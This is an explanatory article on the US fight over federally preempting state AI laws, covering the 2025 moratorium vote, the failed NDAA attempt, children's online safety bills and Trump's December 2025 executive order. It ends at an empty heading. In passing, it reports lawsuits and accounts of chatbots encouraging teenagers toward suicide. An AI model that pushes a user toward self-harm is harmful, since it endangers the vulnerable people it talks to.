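# The proposal to trade children's online safety laws for federal preemption of state AI laws

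## State AI laws, children's safety bills and the Senate vote of July 2025

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the US Congress tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. They discussed adding bills on children's online safety to win votes. The attempt failed in early December, and its sponsors never published a text. Earlier that year, a ban on state AI laws had failed in the Senate, in large part because of how it would have affected laws protecting children.

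States have passed most of the AI laws in the United States. In 2024 state legislatures passed more than 130 bills to regulate AI, while Congress passed four of the more than 220 before it, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*. Maine requires companies to tell consumers when they might mistake a chatbot for a person, and Colorado's law covers discrimination by automated systems in high-stakes decisions. AI companies complain that such varied laws create a patchwork, and the states reply that Congress has left them to regulate AI.

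### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, when the statute's structure and purpose show that intent. If Congress set a national rule on when chatbots must identify themselves and barred states from enforcing their own, Maine could no longer enforce its law.

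Federal law need not displace all state law. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed. The federal health privacy rule is a floor, and HHS's *My state law provides greater privacy protections on patients' HIV information* confirms that a state may forbid disclosing a patient's HIV status even where the federal rule would permit it. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. A 1976 law, summarised by Legis1, sets a ceiling for medical devices by barring states from adding to the federal requirements. ChangeLab Solutions' *Preemption* observes that businesses tend to prefer ceilings, because a floor requires them to meet a minimum without limiting what else a state may require.

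A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from passing or enforcing certain laws for a set number of years. Congress can suspend state rules this way without writing federal rules to replace them, as the ten-year moratorium that House Republicans proposed in May 2025 would have done. A carve-out is a clause that exempts some state laws from preemption. For instance, a moratorium on AI laws might let states enforce their laws against child sexual abuse material.

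A contested measure is easier to pass as part of the defense bill, the NDAA. On its own, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and leaders may never schedule it. Congress reliably passes the NDAA, and a member who dislikes a measure inside it has to vote against the whole defense package to stop it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) notes that lawmakers often add unrelated legislation to the NDAA. At the end of each year, members bargain to get their priorities into must-pass bills (Axios, 2024). In December 2024, supporters of a children's safety bill were trying to get it into one.

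### The Kids Online Safety Act

That bill was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), sponsored by Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee). It would make platforms give minors the most protective settings by default and give parents more control over their children's accounts. Its most disputed provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. The Senate version applies this duty to product design, and the harms include mental health disorders, addictive behavior and bullying. For example, a company whose endless scroll kept thirteen-year-olds awake late into the night would have to take reasonable steps to address the problem or risk action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

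The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 on July 30, 2024, as part of a larger package, the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act. The package also included an update of the 1998 children's privacy law and a ban on targeted advertising to children (Miller, 2024, *Child Online Safety Law Clears the US Senate, But Faces Uncertainty*). Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voted against it. According to Millar and Marshall, they objected that the bill could be used to censor information and that it made platforms responsible for harms it did not clearly define.

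The House never voted on the bill. Its Republican leaders objected to the duty of care and to the FTC's role in enforcing it, arguing that both could lead to censorship and violate the First Amendment. CPR News' *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance* (2024) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the principle but that "you've got to get this one right". The American Civil Liberties Union, tech lobbyists and some LGBTQ groups also opposed the bill. It is unclear whether the bill had enough votes to pass. One Republican aide told Axios that it would pass that day if the leadership allowed a vote, but House leaders said it lacked the votes.

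The disagreement continued after that Congress ended. In June 2026 the House passed a version of KOSA without the duty of care, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported. House leaders could accept this version, but it lacked the provision that the Senate sponsors cared about most. An offer to trade "KOSA" for something else is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which version is meant.

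### The first moratorium

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Brett Guthrie, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Most exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy. Scott Brennen, a researcher on state technology policy, told The Markup that the ban was so broad that it appeared to cover social media platforms and state efforts to protect children on them. The House passed the package with the moratorium included.

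In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority if its provisions bear directly on the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws had little to do with the budget. The Texas Tribune explained that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, under which a state that wanted a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure had to hold off regulating AI for ten years.

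The amount of money a state would risk by refusing was disputed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz had first threatened access to a $42 billion broadband program and that a later revision limited the penalty to the new $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the $42 billion was still at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what reconciliation allows, allowed the narrower version to remain.

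Democrats opposed the moratorium, as did Republican senators Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, and a majority of Republican governors. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress to oppose it. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

Blackburn wanted to defend child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. According to Axios (2025), she first privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws along with laws on children's online safety. On June 29, the two senators announced a deal for a five-year pause. Blackburn welcomed it in a statement, quoted by Axios (2025), as exempting state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", and she dropped her plan to strike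 the moratorium from the bill.

### How the carve-out could fail

The agreed text, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's voice or likeness. But this exemption depended on the laws addressing AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

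Suppose a state has taken money from the fund and has a law barring social media companies from showing minors a feed that an algorithm has selected to hold their attention.

1. The pause covers automated decision systems, which the text defines as processes, derived from machine learning or data analytics among other things, that issue a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A company would argue that its feed is one.
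2. The law sets a design requirement for that system. The state can therefore keep enforcing it only if the law qualifies for an exemption.
3. The state points to the words "child online safety" in the list of examples. The company replies that a law on the list must still pass the burden test.
4. The law fails that test, the company continues, because nearly all of its weight falls on algorithms. Algorithms are what the legislature was worried about.
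5. If a court agrees, the exemption is gone and the pause applies. The law stays on the statute book, and for five years the state cannot enforce it.

Lawyers could disagree about the third step. One might read the burden test as applying only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law", which would exempt child safety laws without conditions. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered this reading in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), on the night the text came out. They pointed to a comma between the list and the test, which suggests that the test applies to every item. They added the common-sense argument that common law is general and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act, written almost entirely about AI, very well could. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected.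 They also thought that companies could sue to block enforcement, so a state would face litigation even over a law that ultimately survived.

Cantwell made the case more forcefully and in more detail in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She argued that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law put no undue burden on the company. She listed the cases she thought were at risk, including the suit in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. She also named proposed laws on chatbots, such as a New York bill that would require them to give out suicide hotline information when self-harm comes up. Such a bill has an additional problem, because a law written only for AI chatbots is hard to call "generally applicable".

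R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defends the deal and rejects the idea that the burden test would undercut the exemptions. The free-market think tank instead expected states to stretch the "generally applicable" exception to regulate AI under another name, which might have happened. The text would also have given a state an argument, because it refers to burdens in relation to carrying out a law's "broader underlying purposes", and protecting children is a weighty purpose. Still, R Street does not explain what the burden test would do if it did not narrow the exemptions, and the word "or" weakens the state's case because a burden could be fully justified and still be disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock have the stronger argument, though no court ever had to settle it, and the carve-out was weakest for the laws that dealt most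 directly with AI's effects on children.

### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

On June 30 a coalition of about 130 organisations, many of them children's safety groups, made this objection in a letter to the Senate. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, the letter appears to have prompted Blackburn's change of mind, and she left the deal when Cruz would not remove the burden language. That evening she called the text unacceptable. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. She did not oppose preemption itself, but wanted Congress to pass those laws first.

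Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed outside interests, including China and California's governor, and withdrew the compromise. His claim that it would have passed easily is hard to believe. The Senate had 47 Democrats, and if all of them had voted to strike the provision along with Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Susan Collins of Maine, who backed the Blackburn-Cantwell amendment, that would have made 51 votes without Blackburn. Some of those Republicans might have accepted the deal if Blackburn had stood by it, but the vote would clearly have been close.

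Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, after four in the morning on July 1, and the budget package became law without it. The Congressional Record lists one vote against removal, from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill. Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it. He had already stopped fighting for it and suggested a voice vote, noting that many colleagues would rather not go on record, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. The 99 therefore included senators who had been ready to support some version of the moratorium only hours before.

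Blackburn's reversal angered the Republicans whose help KOSA needed. IAPP reported frustration among leaders of both chambers' commerce committees and judged that her bills had become much less likely to advance. Guthrie said the moratorium idea was not going away, but it was unclear whether its backers would try again for a moratorium alone or combine it with federal legislation of the kind Blackburn had asked for.

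## The attempt in the defense bill, November and December 2025

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the effort on Monday, November 17, 2025, when he told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the defense bill (NDAA). *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that leaders hoped to settle the bill before Thanksgiving, ten days later. The House and Senate had each passed a version by then, and according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, neither contained preemption. Scalise therefore had to persuade the negotiators merging the two versions to add something neither chamber had approved, or win a floor amendment in December.

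The defense bill was a natural choice. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has passed through it. But even if every Republican senator voted together, they would need at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" that same Monday and promised Democrats would block it.

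President Trump backed the idea on Tuesday evening in a Truth Social post, which Quinlan quotes: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." He asked for "one Federal Standard", not just a moratorium, but Congress had no such standard ready. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), Scalise was leading the effort with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and they hoped to prevent new rules in New York and California.

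The White House also had a draft executive order, which leaked that week. The Hill (2025) reported that the order would have created a task force to challenge state AI laws and restricted broadband funding for states whose laws the administration considered too strict. House Republican leaders reportedly urged the White House to hold the order back while they tried to pass preemption through the defense bill. By Friday, November 21, the White House had shelved it, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

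By then, lawmakers writing the defense bill had also objected to the provision. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a giveaway to the tech industry. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected on procedural grounds, telling Politico that negotiators traditionally add outside measures only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree, meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. For AI preemption, those four included Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium in July.

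### What leaders proposed and what others inferred

Cruz and Scalise circulated preemption language on Capitol Hill, according to an Axios report that The Daily Signal summarized on December 2. They never published the language. MacKenzie wrote in the first week that nobody had released even an overview of the proposal's scope or length. On December 4, after the attempt had failed, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still described the text as unclear.

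Some reports filled this gap with the terms of the earlier moratorium. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described a measure that would have stopped states from passing AI laws "for a decade". The House proposal of May had a ten-year term, but Cruz later accepted five years in his deal with Blackburn. The November version could have had either term, a different one, or no expiry date. Bloomberg's sources spoke of preempting "some state laws on AI", which sounds narrower than the May proposal, but the phrase would fit almost any text that exempted some state laws.

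There is less evidence for the other half of the trade, the children's safety bills. On November 25, eight days after Scalise's remark, the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a hearing on 19 such bills. The next day, Toscano and Hayden (2025) of the Institute for Family Studies asked in *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* whether Republican leaders were using child safety as leverage to deregulate AI. They wanted Congress to pass child safety legislation separately from preemption. Citing Politico Pro, they wrote that Capitol Hill insiders widely believed Republican leaders were offering the bills so that child safety advocates would drop their opposition to preemption.

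That report describes what insiders believed about the leaders' motives, and Toscano and Hayden treated the bargain as a possibility. Leaders were reportedly exploring a trade but had not set out its terms, and no Republican leader appears to have offered it in public. It is unclear which of the 19 bills would have gone into the defense bill, whether KOSA would have been among them, whether its Senate sponsors could have restored the duty of care, or whether the AI provision would have exempted state child safety laws.

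The timing supports the insiders' reading, as does Guthrie's position, since he had sponsored the first moratorium and also controlled the children's bills. But his committee kept working on those bills after the defense bill was no longer an option, which it didn't need to do if they were only a bargaining chip for the NDAA. Leaders may have been saving them for another attempt, or the committee may simply have wanted to pass them.

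### The House bills

The hearing took place on December 2 before a subcommittee chaired by Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. The bills differed so much that an offer to add "child safety bills" to the defense bill could have meant almost anything from a study to substantial duties for companies. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025), shows that six of the 19 bills would only produce studies, guidance or public education, such as a report on how minors obtain fentanyl through social media. In contrast, the App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The SAFE Bots Act would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system and give them information about suicide hotlines.

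The two most prominent bills were KOSA and COPPA 2.0, the update of the 1998 children's privacy law. Bilirakis had rewritten KOSA without the duty of care and without a Democratic cosponsor. His text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), instead requires platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four kinds of harm:

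- threats of physical violence
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm caused by deceptive practices

Mental health disorders, addictive behavior and bullying, which the Senate version covers, are missing from this list.

The House bill deals with addictive design differently. The Senate version would require a company whose endless scroll keeps thirteen-year-olds awake to take reasonable steps against the harm. The House version would require the company to offer a setting that limits features causing "compulsive usage", and to set it to the most protective level by default for users it knows are minors. A thirteen-year-old could turn the setting off. Parents could view a teenager's settings and cap the time spent on the platform, but they could change the settings only for children under 13.

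The House version also has its own preemption clause, a single sentence that bars states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". This wording can cover a state law even if it doesn't conflict with the federal one. For example, a platform could obey both the House bill and the state law against attention-holding feeds for minors, but still argue that the state law is void because it relates to the bill's provisions on compulsive usage. The clause makes no exception for stricter state laws, so states could not add stronger protections on the subjects the bill covers. State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, but only to enforce the duties it contains.

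Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, wrote in *The House Throws Spaghetti at the Wall* that several other bills in the package also contained broad preemption language, and it argued for a federal floor that states could exceed. Preemption in the children's bills complicates the idea of a trade, because child safety advocates would have been giving up state laws in both halves of it. Even if leaders had put a perfect carve-out for child safety into the AI provision and added the House version of KOSA, the KOSA clause could still have overridden many of the laws that the carve-out protected.

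Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Congress's Bipartisan Child Online Safety Coalition is Unraveling* that Democrats at the hearing attacked the preemption language and the lack of a duty of care. They included Kathy Castor of Florida, who had been the lead Democratic sponsor of both KOSA and COPPA 2.0 in the House. Blackburn had already criticized the new KOSA in a statement. Guthrie replied that the committee had written the bills to survive constitutional challenges, because a law struck down in court protects no one. He had some reason to worry, since courts had temporarily blocked most of the broader state laws on children's online safety on First Amendment grounds. That concern could justify narrower federal duties, but it does not explain why states should lose laws that courts have upheld.

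### The provision leaves the defense bill

The argument over AI continued through the Thanksgiving recess. On December 1, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that House leaders wanted the moratorium in the defense bill at Trump's request, but that congressional leaders would not let the dispute keep the bill from passing. Because the NDAA had to pass, its negotiators had little interest in a provision that might lose it votes.

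Rogers's doubts now went beyond procedure. He told Politico that the proposal had "kind of lost its momentum" and lacked enough support. Senate Majority Leader John Thune also signaled that the Senate would not support it, according to Particle.news' *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill*. A news digest is weak evidence of Thune's position, but the report is consistent with the difficulty of getting 60 votes in the Senate.

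On December 2, the day of the children's safety hearing, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that leaders were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The children's bills therefore got their first hearing just as the defense bill stopped being an option. They would also have struggled to meet the condition Rogers had set in November. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, opposed the new versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, so the responsible committees were no closer to agreement on them than on AI preemption. Adding the children's bills to the defense bill would have given negotiators a second dispute to settle.

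Negotiators released the final text on Sunday, December 7, without the moratorium, as StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported. Congress enacted the NDAA that month. Among other AI provisions, it requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI models perform, but it leaves state AI laws in force.

The children's bills went ahead separately. On December 11 the subcommittee approved 18 of them, but left out the RESET Act, which would bar anyone under 16 from having a social media account. Sixteen passed by voice vote. KOSA passed 13 to 10 and COPPA 2.0 passed 14 to 10, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Many Democrats opposed these two because of their preemption clauses. Pallone said at the session that they would "forever close the door on greater state protection for kids", as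 quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel Advances 18-Bill Kids’ Online Safety Package*. House Republican leaders now had a KOSA they could accept, but it lacked the broad agreement that had made the Senate version attractive to attach to other legislation.

### The executive order of December 11

Unable to use the defense bill, Trump announced on December 8 that he would issue a "ONE RULE" executive order that week. He signed it on December 11, the same day as the subcommittee's votes. An executive order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress can, so this one relies on lawsuits, federal money and existing federal powers. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) keeps the main elements of the November draft. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify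 "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws are to lose access to certain leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows. States and territories had about $21 billion left over in total, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The order also directs Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the administration's policy. They may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, a carve-out Blackburn had failed to secure in June. They also may not propose preempting such laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms, or on a state's own use of AI.

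This protection has two limits. First, it covers only laws that are "otherwise lawful", so the drafters could treat a state's chatbot law as unprotected if the administration believed it violated the First Amendment, even though the law's purpose was child safety. Second, the exemption applies only to the legislative recommendation. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no exemption for child safety. If a state required chatbots to stop romantic conversations with minors, the Commerce Department could still list that law as onerous, the task force could sue over it, and the state could lose its share of the broadband money, even though the order barred the two drafters from proposing to preempt the law. Lau and colleagues reported that Sacks said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety, but the order does not require the administration to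 keep that promise.

The instruction also could not bind Congress, which could adopt, narrow or ignore the exemption. The version of KOSA that the subcommittee approved that day had its own clause that would preempt state child safety laws.

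## The case for the trade and the cases against it

The officials and groups who pushed for preemption in late 2025 talked mostly about business costs and China. Few publicly explained why children's safety bills belonged in the same package, and the clearest defense of the trade did not appear until summer 2026. Opponents said much more, and some of their reasons conflicted.

### Conflicting state rules and competition with China

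David Sacks set out the argument in a post on X on December 8. He argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media group, quotes his warning about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes, often in contradiction with each other". Congress's power to set national rules does not mean it should block state rules before it has any of its own. Sacks also cited more than a thousand AI bills proposed in the states, which overstates what companies have to obey. BriefGlance's *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025) puts the number enacted in 2025 at nearly 100.

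Supporters worried most about California. Sacks told Republicans that their own states' laws would have little effect while states like California "have the most market power". Scalise, as quoted by Winsome Marketing, wanted to stop "states like California that wreck the ability to innovate" and compared them to Europe. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Cruz, had argued in a June fact sheet that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country and that the United States risked losing its lead to China. Trump gave the same warning about China in November.

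Industry groups focus on cost. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, told the Senate during the first moratorium fight that a pause would spare startups from "navigating 50 different regulatory frameworks". The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion over the decade to 2035, as S&P Global (2025) reported. The estimate combines lower procurement costs with extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, so it depends heavily on how much of that boom state laws would prevent.

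The industry also paid for advertising. On November 24, Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial funding, began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, Build American AI, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. Building America's Future, a group funded by Elon Musk and other donors, bought advertisements blaming "liberal states" for losing the AI race, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

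Polls don't settle whether Leamer was right about public demand. Toscano and Hayden cite a poll by their own institute and YouGov in which voters opposed putting preemption in the defense bill by three to one, but a voter could oppose that and still want national rules. Opponents also cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, but it doesn't show whether they wanted Congress or the states to write those rules.

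California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed the economic argument in a letter to congressional leaders, noting that his state has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies despite a long record of regulating technology (California Attorney General, 2025). This is decent evidence that California's earlier laws, such as its privacy law, didn't drive the industry away. It can't show how the newer AI laws will affect the industry, since the state's law on frontier models was about two months old. House Democrats pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed that law and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it. But OpenAI praised it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", which is compatible with wanting a single national standard.

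### The argument for pairing the two

The argument for adding children's bills starts from how the first moratorium failed. Blackburn had said Congress must pass protections like KOSA before it blocked state laws. If Congress did both in one bill, children in states that have never regulated chatbots or social media would gain some protection, and senators who shared Blackburn's concern would have a reason to vote yes.

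A legal argument also supports pairing preemption with federal rules of some kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. It also cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The children's bills would regulate private companies, but only on the subjects they cover, so they would do little to justify overriding a state law on hiring software.

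Hardly any supporter publicly defended the trade at the time. Trump came close on November 18, when he wrote that Congress could set a federal standard "in a way that protects children AND prevents censorship", as quoted in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), but he didn't name a bill. Sacks said states would still be able to regulate for child safety, but such a carve-out leaves state laws in place without adding any federal protection. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, published after the December executive order, the America First Policy Institute separates protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates" and asks Congress for standards that protect families. Leamer also endorsed a broader federal framework late in the fight, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. These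 statements favor a national standard with room for child safety, but they don't defend trading KOSA or similar bills for preemption.

Some members of Congress might have listened to such a defense. Moderate Democrats and members of the California delegation had told Punchbowl News that they were interested in a federal AI law that preempts state laws, but not in pausing state laws before a federal standard was in place. Several conservative Republicans felt the same way, according to the Punchbowl article, which The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) reprints.

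Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, made the case openly in July 2026, after the White House had revived the idea. "Preemption is a bargain," wrote Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, and the more state law Congress overrides, the more protection it must provide in return. A federal floor asks little of the states, but it also leaves most of the patchwork in place. He prefers conflict preemption, which overrides only the state laws that directly interfere with federal law. Field preemption largely stops states from regulating a subject at all, and for that he would require a long list of protections:

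- the duty of care in the Senate's KOSA
- parental consent before minors download apps
- age verification on pornography websites
- a right to sue chatbot companies

By this measure, the 2025 trade would probably have offered too little. The House version of KOSA had no duty of care, and a ban as broad as the earlier moratorium would have been much closer to field than to conflict preemption. Thayer's argument supports a trade that Republican leaders could have proposed, but is hard to use to defend the one insiders thought they had in mind.

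### What parents' and child safety groups said

The trade depended on winning over child safety advocates, or at least making it awkward for them to object, but they objected anyway. On the evening of December 1, before the House hearing on the children's bills, bereaved parents projected slogans such as "AI Amnesty Harms Kids" onto the National Gallery of Art in Washington. One of them was Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after what Schott describes as depression caused by TikTok. BriefGlance quoted her as saying that tech companies wanted to use "watered-down kids safety legislation as a bargaining chip".

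The parents had a practical reason to distrust the trade, since they had failed for years to get protections from Congress but had won some from the states. Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance said preemption would mean "losing the only real protections we've won". McComas, an advocate, told CBS News that she and others had got several such laws passed in Maryland, including one on AI that year. She said wiping them out would be "a death sentence for some children".

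These groups did want federal legislation. On December 5, twenty-two of them, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay and ParentsSOS, asked Trump not to sign his executive order and to work with Congress on a robust federal standard for child safety and AI. They wanted a federal floor passed before any preemption, and insisted in their letter, published in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), that the standard not "tie the hands of states".

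Child safety groups had good reason to refuse the trade. The House bills published in November lacked the protection they valued most and would have overridden some of their state laws as well. A supporter of the trade could reply that refusing might leave them with no federal protection at all, because Congress had already failed to pass child safety legislation without AI preemption. KOSA had cleared the Senate in 2024 but never got a vote in the House. That would have been a serious argument if leaders had offered the Senate version.

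### States' freedom to respond to new harms

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the officials who run state governments' technology, also addressed the pairing. In a November 26 letter to congressional leaders, its executive director, Doug Robinson, described the preemption efforts as "purportedly being advanced in the name of online safety for children" and argued that they would stop states from protecting children (NASCIO, 2025). His wording suggests that people outside Congress already understood the two issues to be linked, but "purportedly" also suggests that he had not seen a firm offer.

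Robinson noted that 45 states already criminalize AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material. This is probably his weakest example, because negotiators could easily exempt those laws, and the June deal between Cruz and Blackburn listed them as exempt. Writing an exemption for a harm that nobody has noticed yet is much harder. Legislatures acted on companion chatbots after reports that the programs had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and someone drafting exemptions a few years earlier might not have thought to include them.

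Thirty-six attorneys general also warned in a November 25 letter that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with chatbots, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from Tennessee, Utah and South Carolina. They asked Congress to work with the states on federal regulation. Bonta, who also signed this letter, had argued in his own that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

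However, a floor would not give companies what they wanted, because they would still face up to fifty sets of rules if every state can respond to each new harm in its own way. Thayer concedes that a floor does little about this. The disagreement is therefore partly about which mistake is worse. A national rule that is too weak leaves people unprotected until Congress acts again, which may take years, while a bad state law can burden companies and users well beyond that state.

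### Laws that have nothing to do with children

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the trade would also remove laws unrelated to children. His organization was one of more than 250 that had signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), along with unions, civil rights organizations and several parents' groups. The signers were concerned about AI's use in hiring, health care, policing and setting rents, as well as its effects on minors. They also feared that without state transparency rules, regulators couldn't find out how a system worked and so would struggle to enforce even general laws against discrimination.

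Some supporters wanted preemption in large part because it would remove state laws unrelated to children. Sacks dismissed state rules against "algorithmic discrimination" as "ideological meddling", and the America First Policy Institute wanted to override Colorado's law for similar reasons.

Two state laws, one real and one hypothetical, can only illustrate the problem, because Republican leaders never published a text. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The hypothetical law, a typical one, bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from competing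 landlords.

| Federal law | California's chatbot law | State law on rent-setting software |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket preemption | California cannot enforce it | The state cannot enforce it |
| Preemption with a child safety carve-out | The rules for minors survive; the suicide procedure for adults may not | The state cannot enforce it |
| A federal floor for child safety, joined to AI preemption | The rules for minors survive if the AI provision also exempts them | The state cannot enforce it |

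If Congress used the broad wording of May 2025, blanket preemption would cover AI systems, including chatbots, and automated decision systems. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examines children's online safety as one of five areas of state law that the moratorium might void. Software that recommends rents is very likely an automated decision system, so a state law banning it would very likely be covered too. Tenants might still sue under ordinary antitrust law if Congress left it alone, but they would generally have to prove that the landlords had agreed to act together, which the state ban makes unnecessary.

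A carve-out would save much of SB 243, but the law also protects adults. A company could argue that the suicide procedure is a child safety measure only when the user is a child, and that California can no longer require it for adults. If the carve-out also had a burden test like the one in the June deal, the rules for minors would be in doubt too, because the whole law is about AI.

The case for the trade is strongest if the federal child safety rules are a floor that states can exceed. Suppose Congress required every chatbot to tell minors that it is an AI system and to give them a suicide hotline number. Children in states without a chatbot law would gain both protections, and California could keep its three-hour reminders. But if Congress exempted stronger state laws only from the child safety section, a company could still argue that the separate AI section overrides SB 243, so Congress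 would need to put the exemption in both sections.

The tenants lose their law in all three cases, and no children's bill gives them a federal rule in exchange. A child safety advocate might reasonably accept the third design, but that design would not answer Hall's objection.

### A favor to technology companies

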